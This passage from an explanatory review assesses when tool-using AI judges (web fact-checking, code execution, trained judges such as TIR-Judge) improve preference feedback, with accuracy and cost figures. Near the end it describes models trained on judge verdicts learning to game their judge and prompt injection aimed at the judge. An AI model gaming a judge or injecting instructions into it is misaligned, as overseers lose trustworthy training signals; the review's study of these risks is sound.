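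The baseline scores are averages over five runs, but the judge with tools ran only once, so its variation between runs is unknown. Sampling error is less of a worry than on the factual set. In the least favourable case, where the two ArenaHard judges never got the same pair wrong, the gain of 4.6 points would still be about 2.3 standard errors. This gain is the study's best evidence that tools can improve on a good prompt in maths.

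Findeis and colleagues conclude that their method suits the harder problems of RewardMATH. The problems are harder than grade-school arithmetic, but the pairs were much easier to judge. The ArenaHard judge got 88% of them right without any tools. The contrast is more likely due to the kind of mistake involved. The wrong solutions on RewardMATH come from a range of models, and nobody selected the problems for GPT-4o's failures, so a calculation may be able to expose more of the mistakes.

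Authorship may also matter here. According to *AceMath* (2024), people wrote the correct solutions in RewardBench's maths pairs, and these tend to be shorter than the ones models write. RewardMATH removes that clue by using a correct solution that GPT-4 has rewritten, but GPT-4's style may now mark the right answer, whereas it marked the wrong one in the APPS pairs. A judge biased towards GPT-4's writing would then score higher, which could explain part of the high baseline scores.

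The scores above 92% are also not comparable with other published results on RewardMATH. Kim and colleagues gave each problem nine wrong solutions because they think that comparing the correct solution with only one wrong solution does not test a reward model sufficiently. *AceMath* reports that most reward models score around 30% or lower on the full task. If a judge were right on 92.75% of pairs and its mistakes were independent, it would prefer the correct solution to all nine wrong ones only about half the time, since $0.9275^9 \approx 0.51$. Real mistakes tend to cluster on the same problems, so the true figure would probably be higher, but Findeis and colleagues did not run the full task.

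## Deciding whether tools are worth using for feedback at scale

### Losses on other tasks

Preference data collected in bulk usually includes more than long factual answers, hard code and maths. Findeis and colleagues found that the tools lowered agreement on RewardBench's chat and safety pairs by less than 2 points at worst, and raised it slightly for the judge that used GPT-3.5-Turbo. A 2-point loss would mean about 31 more wrong verdicts among the 1,554 pairs.

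The researchers also tried easier versions of the target tasks. For short factual answers, they used 400 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each answer covers a single fact in about a sentence or less. The tools raised agreement a little on these. On RewardBench's maths pairs, they helped the simpler baselines a lot but made little difference to the ArenaHard judge.

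GPT-4-type judges are almost always right on the easy coding exercises in HumanEval without tools. Adding the tools lowered agreement by up to 9 percentage points, or about 15 more wrong verdicts in a subset of 164 pairs. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the code interpreter adds noise.

A little arithmetic shows why noise matters so much on easy tasks. Suppose the baseline judge is right on a share $a$ of pairs, and the tools correct a share $c$ of its wrong verdicts and spoil a share $s$ of its right ones. Agreement then changes by

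$$(1-a)\,c - a\,s$$

With $a = 0.97$, tools that corrected every mistake would still do net harm if they spoiled more than about 3% of the right verdicts. With $a = 0.38$, the ArenaHard judge's score on hard code, spoiling 3% of the right verdicts loses about one point, while correcting mistakes could gain up to 62. So the same code tool can be very useful on one set of programs and harmful on another. Tools also have to become more reliable as judges improve, or they will start to make the verdicts less accurate.

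### How many target pairs make tools worthwhile

Suppose a share $q$ of the pairs belongs to the target tasks, where the tools gain $g$ points, and the tools lose $l$ points on the rest. Overall agreement improves if

$$q\,g > (1-q)\,l \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

This rule is not in the paper, but the paper provides numbers for it. The table uses the ArenaHard judge's gains and a 2-point loss elsewhere, which is the upper end of the losses Findeis and colleagues report.

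| Target pairs resemble | Gain with tools | Share needed to break even |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hard code (APPS) | 34 points | 6% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | 4.6 points | 30% |
| Long factual answers | 2 points | 50% |

The 6% figure is fairly robust. If the tools' gain on hard code is really 22 points, as it would be against a baseline with no bias towards GPT-4's programs, the required share rises only to 8%. The 50% figure is much less certain, because the 2-point gain could be luck, and if the true gain is zero, no share is large enough. By this rule, tools are never worth using for maths problems like the GSM8K set, where the ArenaHard judge did better without them.

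A team that judges only code should use the HumanEval loss instead. With $l = 9$ and $g = 34$, about 21% of its pairs would have to be as hard as the APPS problems for the gains to offset the losses.

All this assumes that nobody can sort the pairs beforehand. A developer who knows that one batch comes from programming contests can turn on the code tool only for that batch.

### The cost of checking facts

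Agreement is only half of the decision, since fact-checking takes a lot of model calls. The prompts that Findeis and colleagues published allow a rough count, which they do not give themselves. For a pair with $N$ facts in each answer, the judge makes:

- 2 calls for the domain check
- 2 calls to split the answers into facts
- $2N$ calls to make the facts self-contained
- $2N$ calls to mark them true or false
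- 1 call for the final decision

That is $4N + 5$ calls, plus up to $6N$ web searches at the default limit of three per fact. With 20 facts per answer, one verdict takes 85 calls and up to 120 searches, compared with one call for the pick-best judge. The true number of calls is probably higher, because the model also has to decide how many searches to run. Doubling an answer's length roughly quadruples the text the model processes in the rewriting step, because each rewriting call includes the surrounding answer as context.

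A gain of 2 points means one more correct verdict in every 50 pairs. At 85 calls a pair, the ArenaHard judge would need about 4,250 calls and up to 6,000 searches for each extra correct verdict on long factual answers. Measured against the pick-best judge, the tools need only about 470 calls per extra correct verdict, but the ArenaHard prompt gives most of that gain without tools.

Checking code takes much less compute than checking facts with web search, and it also produced the larger gain in accuracy. Each pair of code responses needs two calls for the domain check, two sessions with the interpreter and one final call, although each session may involve several rounds of writing and running code.

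### Better prompts and repeated judging

Findeis and colleagues recommend testing simpler set-ups before adding tools. Lail and Markham (2026), who both work at the company Composo AI, systematically tested four cheap methods in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, using 1,753 of the four-answer examples from RewardBench 2. The judge scored every answer from 1 to 10, and its verdict counted as correct only if the right answer scored higher than all the others.

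Two of the methods produced nearly all of the improvement. One adds a sentence to the prompt about what matters for that category of question, such as whether the steps of a mathematical argument are valid. The other scores each answer eight times and takes the mean.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4, one score | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one score, added sentence | 74.7% | about 1.0 |
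| GPT-5.4, eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores, added sentence | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Best small model, eight scores, added sentence | 85.8% | 1.3 |

Showing the judge an example with its score, or passing uncertain cases from a small model to a large one, gave no further improvement at a similar price. Most of the benefit of repeated scoring came from the first three scores.

These gains may be smaller for a judge that has to choose between two answers, because it has no ties for repetition to break. With a single score, 20.4% of the examples ended in a tie, and every tie counted as wrong. Using eight scores cut the ties to 4.5%. In the extreme case where every tie was between the right answer and one other, breaking ties by coin flip would raise accuracy to about 82% with a single score and about 84% with eight.

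Averaging also removes only random error. A judge that leans towards GPT-4's faulty program will pick it even more reliably after eight attempts, so repetition can't replace running the code. The added sentence raised accuracy by 12 points on maths and 3.3 on safety, but any change on factual questions was within the margin of error. The safety sentence is an instruction to look for an appropriate refusal, and might partly replace the safety tool that Findeis and colleagues proposed, at almost no cost.

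Lail and Markham did not test tools, and they turned off the models' reasoning. A judge that reasons before it scores may benefit less from repetition.

### Judges trained to use tools

A developer could also train a model to use tools, and Themis is one example. Findeis and colleagues could not get it to beat guessing, and suspected their set-up might be at fault. That now looks less likely, because You and colleagues ran Themis's released code on three benchmarks and got 50.2% to 52.0%. It did well only on RewardBench's easy chat pairs, at 82.7%. Themis also depends on a customised, fine-tuned model, so developers can't simply attach it to a newer commercial model.

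Xu and colleagues had much more success with TIR-Judge, a small judge that learns when to run code. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of answers whose correctness can be checked, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model picked the right answer in 65.5% of pairs. Its accuracy was 65.7% with access to a code interpreter and 75.7% after training. To check how much of the gain came from running code, they trained another version on the same data with code execution disabled. It did worse than TIR-Judge on reasoning and following instructions, and slightly better on chat and safety.

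One of their examples shows what code adds. A prompt asks for a letter entirely in capitals that uses the letter O at least 40 times. The untrained model counts by reading and finds 23 Os in the first response. It decides that both responses fail and picks the wrong one. TIR-Judge writes a few lines of Python, counts 58 Os in the first response, and finds lower-case text in the other.

Training TIR-Judge used about 26,000 preference pairs and took 24 to 48 hours on eight H100 processors, or roughly 200 to 400 processor-hours. The trained judge was no slower than comparable judges that reason only in text, because Xu and colleagues had favoured training examples with short solutions and few tool calls. For a team that needs millions of verdicts, training a judge once could cost far less than making 85 calls per pair, although TIR-Judge can't search the web.

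In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge that can use tools. They made 27,000 training pairs without human labels by having the same model answer each question with and without a source document, and labelling the answer written with the document as better. Their judge scored 91.3% on test sets of Wikipedia, scientific and medical questions. GPT-4o scored 54.1% on the same sets without tools and 62.8% with them.

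The 91.3% score probably overstates how well the judge checks facts. Hu and colleagues built the test pairs the same way as the training pairs, so a judge can learn what an answer written from a document looks like. When they trained a judge without tools on the same data, its score rose from 54.2% to 68.0%. On RewardBench, their tool-using judge scored 77.7%, slightly below the 78.5% of a similar-sized judge without tools.

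For maths, *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to check each solution in two directions. The forward check follows the steps from the problem to the answer. The backward check starts from the answer and tests whether it meets all the conditions in the problem, which might catch a missing year in the lemon tree problem. Both checks can run Python. The model learned first from 15,000 worked examples of checking, then through reinforcement learning on another 50,000 samples.

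Zhang and colleagues tested the checker by having it choose the best of 128 solutions to each problem. On the MATH500 benchmark its choice was right 79.0% of the time, against 72.4% for a reasoning model of the same size without tools. On the easier GSM8K problems it reached 93.3%, below the 95.4% of a reward model that scores individual steps without tools. Checking 128 solutions in both directions takes 256 separate checks per problem, each with several rounds of reasoning and code, which is a lot of computation for a gain of a few points.

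### Does the advantage hold up across studies?

You et al. compared five "agentic" judges with three that only reason in text, and found that the agentic judges were not consistently better. TIR-Judge, one of the agentic judges, scored highest on RewardBench (89.1%) and on RM-Bench (83.7%), which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors despite differences in style. On JudgeBench it scored 66.7%, slightly below two of the text-only judges (67.0% and 67.7%). The other four agentic judges scored below the text-only judges on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

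This comparison is weaker evidence against tools than it seems. All the models had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the text-only judges were trained specifically to judge, while some of the agentic ones were general models following a procedure. One of the five, Multi-Agent Verification, mainly splits the assessment among several checkers. The comparison also leaves out OpenReward and the judge by Findeis and colleagues. The benchmarks consist of fixed answer pairs, and a judge can decide many of them by reading alone. You and colleagues acknowledge that such tests only partly capture the value of seeking evidence.

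Comparing the same model with and without tools is more informative. The first three rows below come from Hu and colleagues, and the next two come from Xu and colleagues.

| Model | Test | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | Long factual answers | 54.1% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Long factual answers | 51.6% | 56.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Long factual answers | 58.3% | 63.2% |
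| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PPE Correctness | 74.8% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | RewardBench | 93.4% | 90.1% |

These results look much like those from 2025. Search helped with long factual answers, and code execution helped on a benchmark with checkable answers but hurt results where the model was already above 90%. Most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain on PPE Correctness came from prompts with countable requirements, where its score rose from 75% to 84%. Its score fell by about a point on short Python problems.

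*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is the best test on newer models. An AI agent clicked through a web application for up to 30 steps, and the judge then saw a record of what happened along with the code. On 6,858 pairs of websites with human votes, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the voters 65.6% of the time when it saw only the code and 69.1% when it also saw the record. A single screenshot was enough to reach 67.6%. GPT 5.6 Luna did not improve significantly. Chi and colleagues chose both models partly for their low cost, so stronger models may behave differently.

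The same method helped more with faults than with preferences. Given a game and a list of features, the stronger GPT 5.6 Sol recognised 63.0% of the broken features by inspecting the code and 71.1% when it could also play the game. It recognised working features about equally well either way (91.0% and 92.1%). So even a fairly recent model missed some faults when reading the code that it could find by playing the game.

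### Training and overseeing other models

If judges supervise increasingly capable models, a weaker judge will sometimes have to check a stronger model's work. Tools could make this possible where checking an answer takes less skill than producing it. The GPT-3.5-Turbo judge scored 71% on hard code, where the answers included programs written by GPT-4. This is encouraging, but a stronger model may have run the judge's tests.

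Chi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They asked GPT 5.6 Luna to repair broken games and check its own repairs, then had GPT 5.6 Sol, a stronger model, assess the results. After five attempts, Luna had fixed 75.5% of the faults when it had a tool for playing the games, and 55.4% when it could only inspect the code. The tool also brought Luna's reports of success closer to Sol's assessment, though Luna was checking only its own work.

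A judge that writes its own tests can only catch failures those tests cover, and a more capable model may make mistakes they miss. Training a model on the judge's verdicts makes this worse, because the model will drift towards failures the judge doesn't catch. With the fact-checking tool, for instance, a model might learn to fill its answers with well-documented facts and leave out true ones that are hard to find online. Findeis and colleagues did not train a model on their judge's verdicts, so it is unknown whether this would happen.

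Chi and colleagues did train models, using two reward models as judges. One judge was given only a website's code, and the other only a record of an agent using the website. The model trained with the usage-record judge wrote 35.7% less code than the one trained with the code-only judge, and its websites failed to build 11.5% of the time instead of 18.7%. This suggests that better evidence can make a better training signal. But each trained model also scored higher under its own judge than under the other one, so part of what it learned was how to score well with that particular judge.

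Tools also give the model being judged new ways to interfere with its judge. You et al. warn of prompt injection, in which the judge follows instructions contained in an answer or web page. A judge that runs submitted code needs a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted permissions, like the one Xu et al. used.

Even a perfect fact-checker and code interpreter would not check an answer's readability or safety. On contested political or moral questions, a search can confirm what people have said, but it can't determine which values an answer should reflect. Findeis and colleagues mostly avoided such questions, and they note that the goal of judging is less clearly defined where experts disagree.

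Findeis and his colleagues warn that relying too much on AI judges could produce misaligned models overfitted to those judges, and say that AI judges should complement human judgement rather than replace it. A developer could keep a set of pairs with careful human labels out of training and regularly check whether the judge still agrees with those labels. For long factual answers, the labellers need time and the means to look things up.
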